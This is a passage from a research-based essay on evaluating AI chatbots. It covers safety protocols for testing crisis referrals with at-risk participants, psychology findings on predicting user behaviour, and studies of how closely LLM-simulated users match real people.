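A clinician should be on call whenever participants can use the chatbot. Sona's clinicians began trying to reach people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. The team could schedule its questionnaires for staffed hours, but 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at weekends, when nobody was on duty. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use of Therabot rose in the middle of the night. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* describes a team reading transcripts twice a week, which can improve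 a product but is too slow to help someone in danger.

A study should have rules for stopping single sessions and for stopping the whole study. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched 100 patients talk to a diagnostic chatbot and could stop a conversation because of a risk of immediate harm, emotional distress, potential clinical harm or a request from the patient. The physician never had to. By the earlier formula, the true rate of stops could still be 3% of conversations. The study had also excluded people who came for mental health problems.

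A second questionnaire can help clinicians reach people they couldn't contact after the first. Only one of Sona's participants told a clinician of current suicidal thoughts. Clinicians had tried and failed to reach this person by phone, email and text after the first questionnaire. A month later the person triggered another alert, answered a text message and described concrete plans. The clinician contacted a local crisis service, which arranged a visit with the police.

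### A session plan for the crisis referral

The following plan suits the finished referral, after formative rounds with actors and proxies.

1. Recruit 15 adults and 15 teenagers with suicidal thoughts in the past month, and 15 people who are worried about a friend or relative. Screen them a week ahead and refer anyone with a current plan or intent to a clinician.
2. Get an ethics committee to approve the script, the stopping rules and the decision not to name the feature until the interview. Freeze the model and its instructions.
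3. Explain on a separate page who may call, and when they would involve the emergency services. Ask participants to repeat this in their own words, then record their location, phone number and an emergency contact.
4. On the day, have a clinician ask how the participant is feeling, and postpone the session if the answer is worrying.
5. Ask the participant to spend 20 minutes on their own phone, talking to the assistant about something that has been weighing on them. The third group talks about the person they are worried about. The researcher and the clinician watch the shared screen from elsewhere and don't mention the referral.
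6. End the session if the participant asks, becomes very distressed or reveals a plan or intent, or if the assistant gives a dangerous reply. The clinician takes over at once. Record these sessions separately and never count them as successes.
7. If the referral hasn't appeared after 20 minutes, show a prepared conversation that contains it. Use the answers to judge whether people understand the referral, but not whether the system detects a disclosure.
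8. Interview the participant, moving from general questions to specific ones, and explain what the test was for. The clinician then checks on them again and helps them write a safety plan if they need one.
9. Call the next day and again after 30 days, and send a text message if nobody answers.
10. Have two people independently assign each failure a place in the chain and a cause. Repair the design and retest it with new participants.
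11. To measure action, give the repaired version to a new group for four weeks, with clinicians on call day and night, and count completed contacts with a crisis service. Suspend the study if an alert fails to reach a clinician or the assistant encourages self-harm, and resume only when the team has found and fixed the cause.

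## What psychology says about predicting users

A test like this takes weeks of clinicians' time, so a team would like to know which parts a model could replace. Psychologists were building models of computer users long before language models existed. The most accurate ones predict how long a practised person takes to do a routine task. A crisis referral depends on other behaviour, such as noticing a banner the twentieth time it appears, or making a call after deciding to make it. Experiments have measured how people behave on average in such situations, but a team can't tell from these averages how people will respond to a new design.

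### Predicting skilled work to a fraction of a second

GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules) is a family of techniques for predicting how people use a system they know well. An analyst writes down the user's goal, the available elementary actions (operators), such as pressing a key or reading a code, and the sequences of actions (methods) that reach the goal. Selection rules determine which method the user chooses if there are several. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes the simplest version, the Keystroke-Level Model, which adds up the times of the elementary actions. An average typist needs about 0.28 seconds per keystroke, so typing a ten-digit helpline number would take about 2.8 seconds, and replacing it with a single button would save about 2.5 seconds.

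Adding up the times of individual actions gives the wrong total when people do several things at once, so a more complex version of GOMS charts which actions have to wait for others. The chain that takes the longest is the critical path, and only changes to it alter the total time.

*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) tested this version on telephone operators who handled calls such as collect and calling-card calls. Their company, NYNEX, was considering a new workstation and estimated that each second saved per call was worth $3 million a year. Gray and colleagues filmed experienced operators handling staged calls on the old workstation and modelled one call from each of 15 categories. They then modelled the same calls on the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. Meanwhile, NYNEX ran a four-month trial with real customers and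 24 operators on each workstation. The analysis covered 72,390 calls.

| Source of the estimate | New workstation compared with the old one | Effect on yearly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation from the design changes | 4.1 seconds faster per call | Saves $12.2 million |
| GOMS models | 0.63 seconds slower per call | Adds about $1.9 million |
| Field trial, after the first month | 0.65 seconds slower per call | Adds almost $2 million |

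The simple calculation counted every keystroke the new design removed, and the faster display of a full screen, as time saved. But operators needed only the first line of the screen to greet a caller, and that line appeared 0.57 seconds later on the new workstation. Removing keystrokes often saved no time, because operators had been pressing those keys while they or the caller talked. In one kind of call, the new procedure moved a keystroke from the beginning, where it added no time, to the end, where it made the call longer.

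These conditions made prediction easier. The operators had at least two years' experience and handled hundreds of calls a day. There was usually only one correct way to handle a call, the workstation prevented many errors, and the outcome measured was time. The models were less accurate while the operators were still learning the new workstation. They predicted it would be 4.2% slower in the first month, but it was 7.1% slower.

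The models were also less accurate for individual categories of call. On each workstation, the predicted length was off by more than 20% for eight of the 15 categories, and for three categories the models were wrong about which workstation was faster. The overall prediction was so accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

Gray and colleagues also didn't have to predict what the callers would say, because they took the callers' words and pauses from the recordings. Calls of the same type varied in length mainly because of the callers. In one staged call, the customer gave far more information than the operator needed, and the call lasted almost twice as long as real calls of that type. Someone confiding in a chatbot is more like the caller than the operator. GOMS could help a team arrange the buttons for a user who has already decided to phone a helpline, but it can't predict whether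 a user will make that decision.

### From intending to act to acting

A simulated user who reads a crisis referral may reply "I'll call them tonight". A real person who said this would be stating an intention, and psychologists have studied how often people act on their intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. It compared the change in intentions with the change in behaviour.

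On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the behaviour than about 64%. Both percentages would be 50% if the treatments had no effect.

A team can't apply a fixed discount to stated intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes two later meta-analyses. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.15, one third as much. In 25 experiments on physical activity and diet, intentions rose by 0.64 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.41, about two thirds as much.

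Behaviour can also change when intentions barely do. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which intentions rose by only 0.07 but behaviour changed by 0.20. A team that measures only intentions could therefore reject a useful referral as well as accept a useless one. In the Dutch helpline trial, that team would have accepted the tailored text, which raised intentions but not clicks.

Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who mean to act and don't. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, a meta-analysis of exercise studies, puts the gap at 48% and attributes it to these people. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews the reasons. Some people forget. In an experiment with young, healthy people, 8% forgot what they intended to do after only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others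 have second thoughts when the time comes, because people who make plans while calm tend to underestimate how strongly they will feel later. In one study, psychotherapy patients who worried about an upcoming appointment were more likely to miss it, even if they had strongly intended to go.

Intentions predict behaviour best when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with less stable ones. Intentions also predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because they have less time and money to do what they intend. Someone whose mood changes by the hour and who has no private place to make a call may be particularly unlikely to act on their intentions.

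A simulation usually ends with the conversation, so it can't show whether a user would later forget to make the call or lose the nerve. A team could instruct 48% of its simulated users not to follow through, but that figure comes from studies of exercise. The team would also have to guess whether the share differs between versions A and B of the referral, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

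### Warnings that people stop noticing

People pay less attention to something they have seen before, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that. It fell less if the warning's appearance changed each time.

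*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment on whether people also stop obeying the warnings. The researchers asked students to install and rate three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. Students were told to reject any app that could, for example, charge their credit card or sell their browsing data. Roughly half the students always saw the same warning design, while the others saw designs that varied in colour, layout or animation. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 71 warnings each.

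At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, they rejected 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the varying one. A test on the first day would have shown no difference between the designs and overestimated how well both would work later.

In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of obeying by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the varying one. With the fixed design, the odds started at about 8 to 1. After 71 warnings, they had fallen to 8 × 0.973^71, or about 1.1 to 1, so a typical student obeyed slightly more than half the time. Compliance partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

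This formula is useful for planning a test, but the 2.7% and 1.2% came from watching people. A crisis banner would need its own figures, since people probably see it less often and have more at stake. The experiment was also limited because the students were doing an assigned task and nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it applied equally to both designs.

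False alarms would be common with crisis referrals. At the 2% false-alarm rate of Koko's classifier, someone who sends an assistant 1,000 ordinary messages would see about 20 mistaken referrals, possibly before needing a real one.

Simulated users don't habituate in this way. Each conversation normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, and a language model given the banner's text processes all of it every time. The team could add to the persona that the user has seen the banner 20 times and no longer notices it, but that would decide the result in advance. If the team instead includes 20 earlier conversations in the model's instructions, it still needs data from real people to check whether the model responds to the repetition as they do.

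### Relying too much on the system

People who work with automated systems often stop checking them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews studies of two related problems. Complacency means monitoring a system too little. Automation bias means giving too much weight to its advice, which leads people to miss problems it doesn't report or to follow wrong recommendations.

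The review found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review explains the mechanism but gives no single effect size that a team could build into a simulation. The amount of over-reliance depends on factors such as the system's reliability and how much else the person is doing.

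A user in crisis who gets no referral might conclude that their condition isn't serious. They might also accept a reassuring but wrong answer about an overdose because the assistant answered their other questions well. A quiet test session with one task would probably make users look more careful than they are at home, where they may be tired, watching a child or writing to a friend at the same time.

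Simulated users have nothing else to do during a conversation, and they may know too much. A language model playing a layperson could recognise a dangerous dose that most laypeople would accept. If the same model plays both the user and the assistant, the simulated user could make the same mistake as the assistant and so fail to notice it. In either case, the simulation would misestimate how often real users catch errors.

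A team can measure over-reliance directly by showing real people prepared transcripts of bad advice, as long as those people are busy with something else. The team counts how many notice the error and tells everyone the correct answer afterwards.

### Why risk factors say little about one person

Personas for crisis tests often include depression, a previous suicide attempt or a recent loss. People with these known risk factors are more likely to become suicidal later, but the factors can't be used to predict what an individual will do.

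*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Joseph Franklin and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. The studies recorded people's characteristics, then tracked who later had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or died by suicide. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for all three outcomes. No broad category of risk factor predicted them much better than the others, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years.

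An invented example shows why even a real risk factor is a poor predictor of who will attempt suicide. Suppose that 1% of a population attempts suicide in a year, and that a fifth of the population has a risk factor that doubles the risk. About 17 in every 1,000 people with the factor would attempt suicide, compared with about 8 in every 1,000 without it. More than 98% of those with the factor would make no attempt, and two thirds of all attempts would come from people without it.

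Franklin and colleagues' result doesn't rule out better predictions from recent messages or from many risk factors together. The average study they analysed lasted nearly ten years, while a crisis referral concerns the next few hours, and the studies rarely combined several risk factors. But a team can't assume either kind of prediction is accurate until someone has tested it on people whose later behaviour is known.

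Some tests don't require predicting what a user would do. To check whether a classifier detects a disclosure, for example, the team only needs realistic messages. But the team does need to predict behavior when it counts how many simulated users "accept help" or "stay safe" after a conversation. Someone with the same depression and the same previous attempt might call a helpline on one night and not on another, and the risk factors in the persona give the language model little basis for choosing between the two.

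### Traits, situations and personas

Personas also tend to include personality traits, such as "reserved" or "anxious". Psychologists have disputed how well traits predict behaviour since Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that the correlation between a person's score on a trait and their behaviour in a particular situation rarely exceeds about 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation in people's behaviour, so most of the variation seemed to depend on the situation.

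Defenders of traits had two main replies. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that single actions are a poor test, because many accidental influences affect them. These influences largely cancel out when researchers average a person's behaviour over many occasions. If r is the correlation between a person's behaviour on two single occasions, the correlation between two averages of n occasions each is:

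n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a person's behavior on one occasion correlates with their behavior on another at only 0.15, averages over two sets of 20 occasions correlate at 0.78. Someone's talkativeness over one month can therefore be a good guide to their talkativeness over the next, even though their talkativeness in one conversation is a poor guide to how much they will talk in another.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied in 1983 that the effects of situations are not much larger. They converted the results of famous experiments, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, into correlations and got around 0.40. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later described stable patterns that a simple trait score misses, of the form "if this happens, the person does that". For example, one child may be aggressive when other children tease them but calm when an adult tells them off, while another child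 does the opposite.

Most psychologists now accept that both traits and situations affect behaviour. A population of personas with realistic traits might reproduce how talkative users are on average over thousands of conversations. But whether a crisis referral works on a particular night may depend on the situation, such as whether someone else is in the room. A person who is open with friends may also become guarded as soon as a chatbot mentions the police. Describing a persona as "reserved" doesn't give the language model any of this information. Sheeran and Webb also report that intentions predict behaviour better than personality does.

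Describing the person and the situation in more detail may not solve the problem, because longer personas can become less distinct from one another inside the model. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) began with personas that gave only an age and a gender, then added attributes such as education, decision style and background. At each stage, they had language models answer questions as these personas and measured how far apart the personas were in the models' internal representations. In one large Qwen model, the average distance fell by 59% as they added detail.

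Internal distances are only indirect evidence, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared the personas' answers with those of real people. They used existing data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, picked pairs of social groups that disagreed strongly, and checked whether the personas for these groups disagreed to a similar degree. The best correlation between human and simulated disagreement was only 0.30, and GPT-4o's correlation for the website ratings was −0.37. Using only strongly disagreeing pairs left less variation to predict, which may have weakened the correlations, so personas might do better across a wider range of groups.

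In the third, more practical test, language models playing customers had to predict whether companies' social media posts and marketing emails would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.80% of the time on average. Detailed customer profiles generated by a language model were right 52.66% of the time, and profiles defined by experts 50.74%, which is about chance if the two outcomes are equally common. The combination of attributes mattered more than the length of the descriptions, which did not explain the decline. Education and gender tended to work well, while political identity and income often made the predictions worse.

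These tests measured opinions and the average response of an audience, which are very different from a private conversation about suicide, but they show that adding biography can make a simulation less accurate. A team should therefore add a detail to a persona only if its own test requires it or if comparisons with real users show that it helps. Some tests require more than an age and a gender, such as a test of advice for someone recovering from anorexia, which has to mention the anorexia.

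### Models trained on psychology experiments

Researchers can train a language model on records of what people did instead of giving it a description of a person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download, on written records of 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants. They called the resulting model Centaur.

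Centaur receives the instructions of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next choice. Binz and colleagues tested it on participants whose data they had left out of its training. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted their choices better than psychologists' specialised models for those tasks. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur covers a much wider range of behaviour than GOMS, including the behaviour of people who are still learning.

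One criticism of Centaur is that it may not follow the instructions it receives. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025) tested it with the instructions removed or replaced by misleading ones, such as an order always to give the same answer. Its predictions often remained close to what participants had chosen under the original instructions. This suggests that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, which may be of little help when the task is really new. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also reported that Centaur could repeat back hundreds of digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Simulated users with such a memory would be a poor guide to which real users forget to call a helpline.

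The most important criticism for simulated users is that a model can predict a person's next choice accurately without being able to produce a realistic series of choices. When Centaur predicts a participant's tenth choice, it is given the participant's nine earlier choices. A simulated user has only its own earlier messages, so an unrealistic message early on can affect everything that follows. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let Centaur generate its own behaviour and found that it differed systematically from people's, even though its predictions were accurate. Binz and colleagues had also fed Centaur's own choices back to it in their original paper, and found that its behaviour resembled people's in several tasks. Both results can be right if the resemblance depends on the task and on which features of behaviour the researchers compare.

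Such errors can build up over a conversation. Suppose that each message from a simulated user has a 95% chance of being one that a real person might have written at that point, independently of the others. The chance that 20 such messages are all realistic is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. A team can reduce this problem by starting from real conversations and asking the model to predict only the user's next step, such as whether they tap the helpline button. This is the kind of prediction that Centaur does best, but the team would first need records of what real users did at that point.

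## How closely simulated users match real ones

To play a user for a whole conversation, a language model needs a persona, a goal, rules about when to reveal information, and a stopping rule. τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test from 2024, combines these parts. It evaluates an agent, a language model that can look up and change a shop's or an airline's records. In one task, the simulated customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent must find this out by asking.

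If the simulated customer gives every detail in the first message, the test can't show whether the agent asks good questions. A designer can tell the model playing the customer to reveal details gradually and not to invent any. The stopping rule usually lets that model end the conversation with a special marker and sets a maximum length. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) made most of their simulated users continue through at least the fourth turn and capped every conversation at ten turns. The stopping rule can decide the result of a safety test. If a simulated user stops as soon as a helpline number appears, the test will miss any dangerous advice the assistant would have given afterward.

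Most simulated users are general-purpose models prompted with written instructions. They are easy to make, but the underlying model was trained to be a helpful assistant and tends to write like one. Profile-based simulators add a description of how one real person writes and behaves, drawn from that person's conversations. Fine-tuned simulators are trained further on messages that real people sent to chatbots, often from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Their output can still need checking. When Liu and colleagues used UserLM-8B, a small fine-tuned simulator from Microsoft, they followed the developers' advice and regenerated any message that had fewer than 3 words or more than 25, or that repeated an earlier one.

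Studies of simulated users need to check separately whether they sound human, whether they give the right success rate, and whether they rank systems correctly, because a simulation can get one of these right and another wrong. Suppose that real users complete 60% of their tasks with version A of a product and 66% with version B. A simulation that gives 75% and 81% ranks the versions correctly, although both rates are 15 points too high. A simulation that gives 63% and 62% is close on both rates but ranks A above B. In either case, the simulated messages might sound just like a person's or nothing like one.

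### Do they sound human?

τ-bench was designed for simulated customers, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran it with people. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. They then had 31 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), play the same customers with the same agent.

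The simulated customers were generally more polite and wordier than the people, and they volunteered more information and complained less. The table compares the people with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that many simulations have used.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
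| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the real person typed only those and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking.

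Zhou and colleagues measured likeness on an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four cover how the simulated users write and react, one covers success rates, and one covers how they rate the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1 from August 2025, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The gap was widest for communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

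More capable models did not reliably score higher. The index tended to rise with capability among OpenAI's models, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and its much stronger successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 61.7. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 59.2. Newer models have replaced all of these, and some may be better at playing users, but a team can't infer that from their scores on other tasks.

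The human data in this comparison have the usual weakness of role-play, because the participants had no real refund at stake. The researchers also used a judge model to remove conversations in which participants played their part badly, which may have excluded some behaviour that was merely messy.

Liu and colleagues avoided role-play by starting from about 1,000 conversations that people had held with chatbots for their own purposes. Their framework, realsim, covers 16 subjects, including mental health, job applications and travel. They summarised each person's task in a sentence, gave that summary to seven simulators, and compared the resulting conversations with the originals.

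Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told only that it was a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a persona invented for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The prompted simulators also praised the chatbot far more often than people did and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Personas tailored to the task widened this gap in disclosure. On a scale where 0 means simulated and real users disclose the same kinds of personal information equally often, GPT-5.2's distance from real users rose from 58.0 with the generic persona to 91.5 with the tailored one. For a crisis feature, this could make detection look easier than it is, because a simulated user who explains everything gives the classifier more evidence than someone who only hints.

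UserLM-8B came closest to real users on most of these measures. Its distance for personal information was 22.7, and it praised the chatbot about as rarely as people did. But it had an advantage, because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which its developers had trained it on. It also failed to reproduce how emotions vary by subject. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when looking for music recommendations, but UserLM-8B did not.

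In the customer-service test, the same model scored 62.0 on the likeness index, below many prompted simulators. It included 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A small model that imitates everyday chat well may not be able to follow a complicated role, so training on human messages doesn't guarantee realism in a different kind of conversation.

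### Do they give the right success rate?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one. The agent therefore failed 36.4% of tasks with people but 22.2% with that simulator, so testing with it alone would have missed about four in ten failures. With the four simulators that developers had fine-tuned to act like users or people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following instructions, not to greater realism.

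"Success" here means that the shop's or airline's database ended up in the expected state. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The comparison between people and simulators is still fair because the same check applied to both, but 63.6% is not the share of satisfied customers. Asking the simulated users for their opinion doesn't solve this, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length.

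A single overall success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. Calibration error prevents this by comparing simulated and real users separately at each level of task difficulty. The researcher takes the gap between the two success rates at each level, ignores whether it is positive or negative, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more conversations:

calibration error = sum of (share of conversations at the level × gap at the level)

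Here is an invented example.

| Tasks | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with real users | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 78% | 12 points | 6 points |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 6 points |
| All | 100% | 65% | 65% | | 12 points |

The overall success rates are identical, but the calibration error is 12 points. A team that looked only at the overall rates would trust the simulation. It would then spend its time on hard tasks that real users often complete and neglect easy tasks where they fail more often than the simulation predicts.

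Even a perfect simulation would not have a calibration error of zero in practice, because chance creates gaps in both directions and the formula counts them all as positive. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, the calibration error was 8.1 points. Some simulators came close to that figure without sounding human. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a calibration error of 8.6 points but a likeness score of only 61.9. GPT-5.1 had a higher likeness score, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. A team that chose its simulator by how natural the messages sound could therefore get a less accurate estimate of the success rate.

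Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt to correct the faults they had found. It instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages expressing emotion became rarer instead of more common. The likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt may exist, but a team would need data from real users to recognise it.

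An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking (November 2025) and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). A company could therefore report an improvement of almost 9 percentage points by switching simulators, without changing its product.

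### Right for some users and wrong for others

Seshadri and colleagues also asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete four tasks each from a set of 18, which ranged from easy to hard. GPT-4o was again the agent and also played the simulated users. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

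The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because dialect and race coincided in the US sample, the study can't separate their effects.

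The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item, in 25.2% of tasks with the first US group and 39.0% with the second. The usual measures of style would not have revealed this difference. Messages averaged 12.6 words in the first group and 12.4 in the second, and 19.1% and 19.7% of them contained polite expressions.

The calibration errors are probably overestimated. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with simulated users, then compared people's results with those same runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and being counted as a 0% task. People's 30.8% success rate on the "0%" tasks in the US may therefore partly reflect bad luck in the simulated runs. This problem affects both dialect groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between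 them. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by sorting tasks by their average result across all their simulators.

Adjusting the simulation reduced the calibration error for some groups but increased it for others. Telling the simulated user to use fewer polite expressions reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical first name and a city in the participants' country reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans.

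Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than real ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones. In real conversations, the most common cause was the user, who might misunderstand the task or do only part of it. A team that studied only simulated failures would learn too little about the help that confused users need.

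### Do they rank systems correctly?

Neither customer-service study can show whether simulated users rank systems correctly, because the people in each study talked to only one agent. If a simulator makes every system look 14 points better than it is, the ranking is still correct, and a small sample of real users may be enough to correct the rates. The ranking can be wrong if the error differs between systems. For example, an agent that never asks questions might do well with simulated users, who volunteer everything, and badly with real ones.

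*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that simulated users can rank systems. It collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. The participants got help with a maths problem or wrote a document such as an email or blog post. They chose their own problem or topic, talked to the assistant for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated it from 1 to 10.

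GPT-4o then played the same users with the same assistants, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the conversations. In the profile-based version, the simulator also received a description that GPT-4o had extracted from the real person's conversation. The description could cover more than 25 traits, such as message length, grammar and how the person gave feedback, as well as what the person knew about the problem or wanted in the document.

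Dou and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares how simulated and real users rank things. The correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents with ordinary prompting, and rose to 0.77 and 0.70 with profiles. The judge model probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement, because even for real conversations its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.83 and 0.89.

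The profiles also improved the simulated messages. In tutoring, real users wrote 15.5 words per message, while simulators wrote 89.5 without a profile and 23.5 with one. For documents, the full profile gave the best rankings, but for tutoring, a description of how the person interacts gave better rankings than the full profile. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a real one.

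These correlations are weaker evidence that simulated users can help choose between similar products. They compare 27 groups, one for each combination of the nine assistants with a difficulty level or document type. For documents, people rated all the assistants except the two Phi-3 models similarly. If people ranked the six Phi-3 groups last, a simulation that also put those six last but ordered the other 21 at random would have an average correlation of about 0.52. The 0.70 therefore shows some ability to rank the better assistants, but much of it could come from recognising the weak ones.

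The profiles may also have made the task easier, because each came from the conversation that the simulation was supposed to reproduce. Someone who lost patience with a weak assistant might get an impatient profile, which could lead the simulator to produce a worse conversation with that assistant. Dou and colleagues later avoided this problem by using one fixed set of profiles to test 18 assistants, including GPT-5. For documents, 17 of the assistants got interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and Phi-3 Medium got 5.57. No people rated all 18, so nobody knows whether the small differences among the 17 are real.

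### What happens when simulated users train an assistant

A simulator's faults matter even more if developers use it to train an assistant, because the assistant adapts to those faults. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026). They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B from 2024, in conversations with different simulated users. Judge models scored each conversation, and the training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. One simulator was a larger Qwen2.5 model told to play a user, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on users' messages from WildChat.

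The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement. At each step, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better reply. The table shows their choices alongside the scores out of 100 that the judge models gave each assistant when it talked to simulated users.

| Assistant | Score with the prompted simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | How often people preferred it to the original |
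|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The prompted simulator predicted people's preferences poorly. In tests with it, the assistant trained on it scored 20 points higher than the original, but people had no clear preference between the two. The two trained assistants scored almost the same with it, although people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 57.3% of direct comparisons. The fine-tuned simulator put that assistant clearly ahead, but it also showed a 12-point gain for the other trained assistant that people did not notice. The judge models may be partly responsible for these mismatches, since both assistants had been trained to score well with them.

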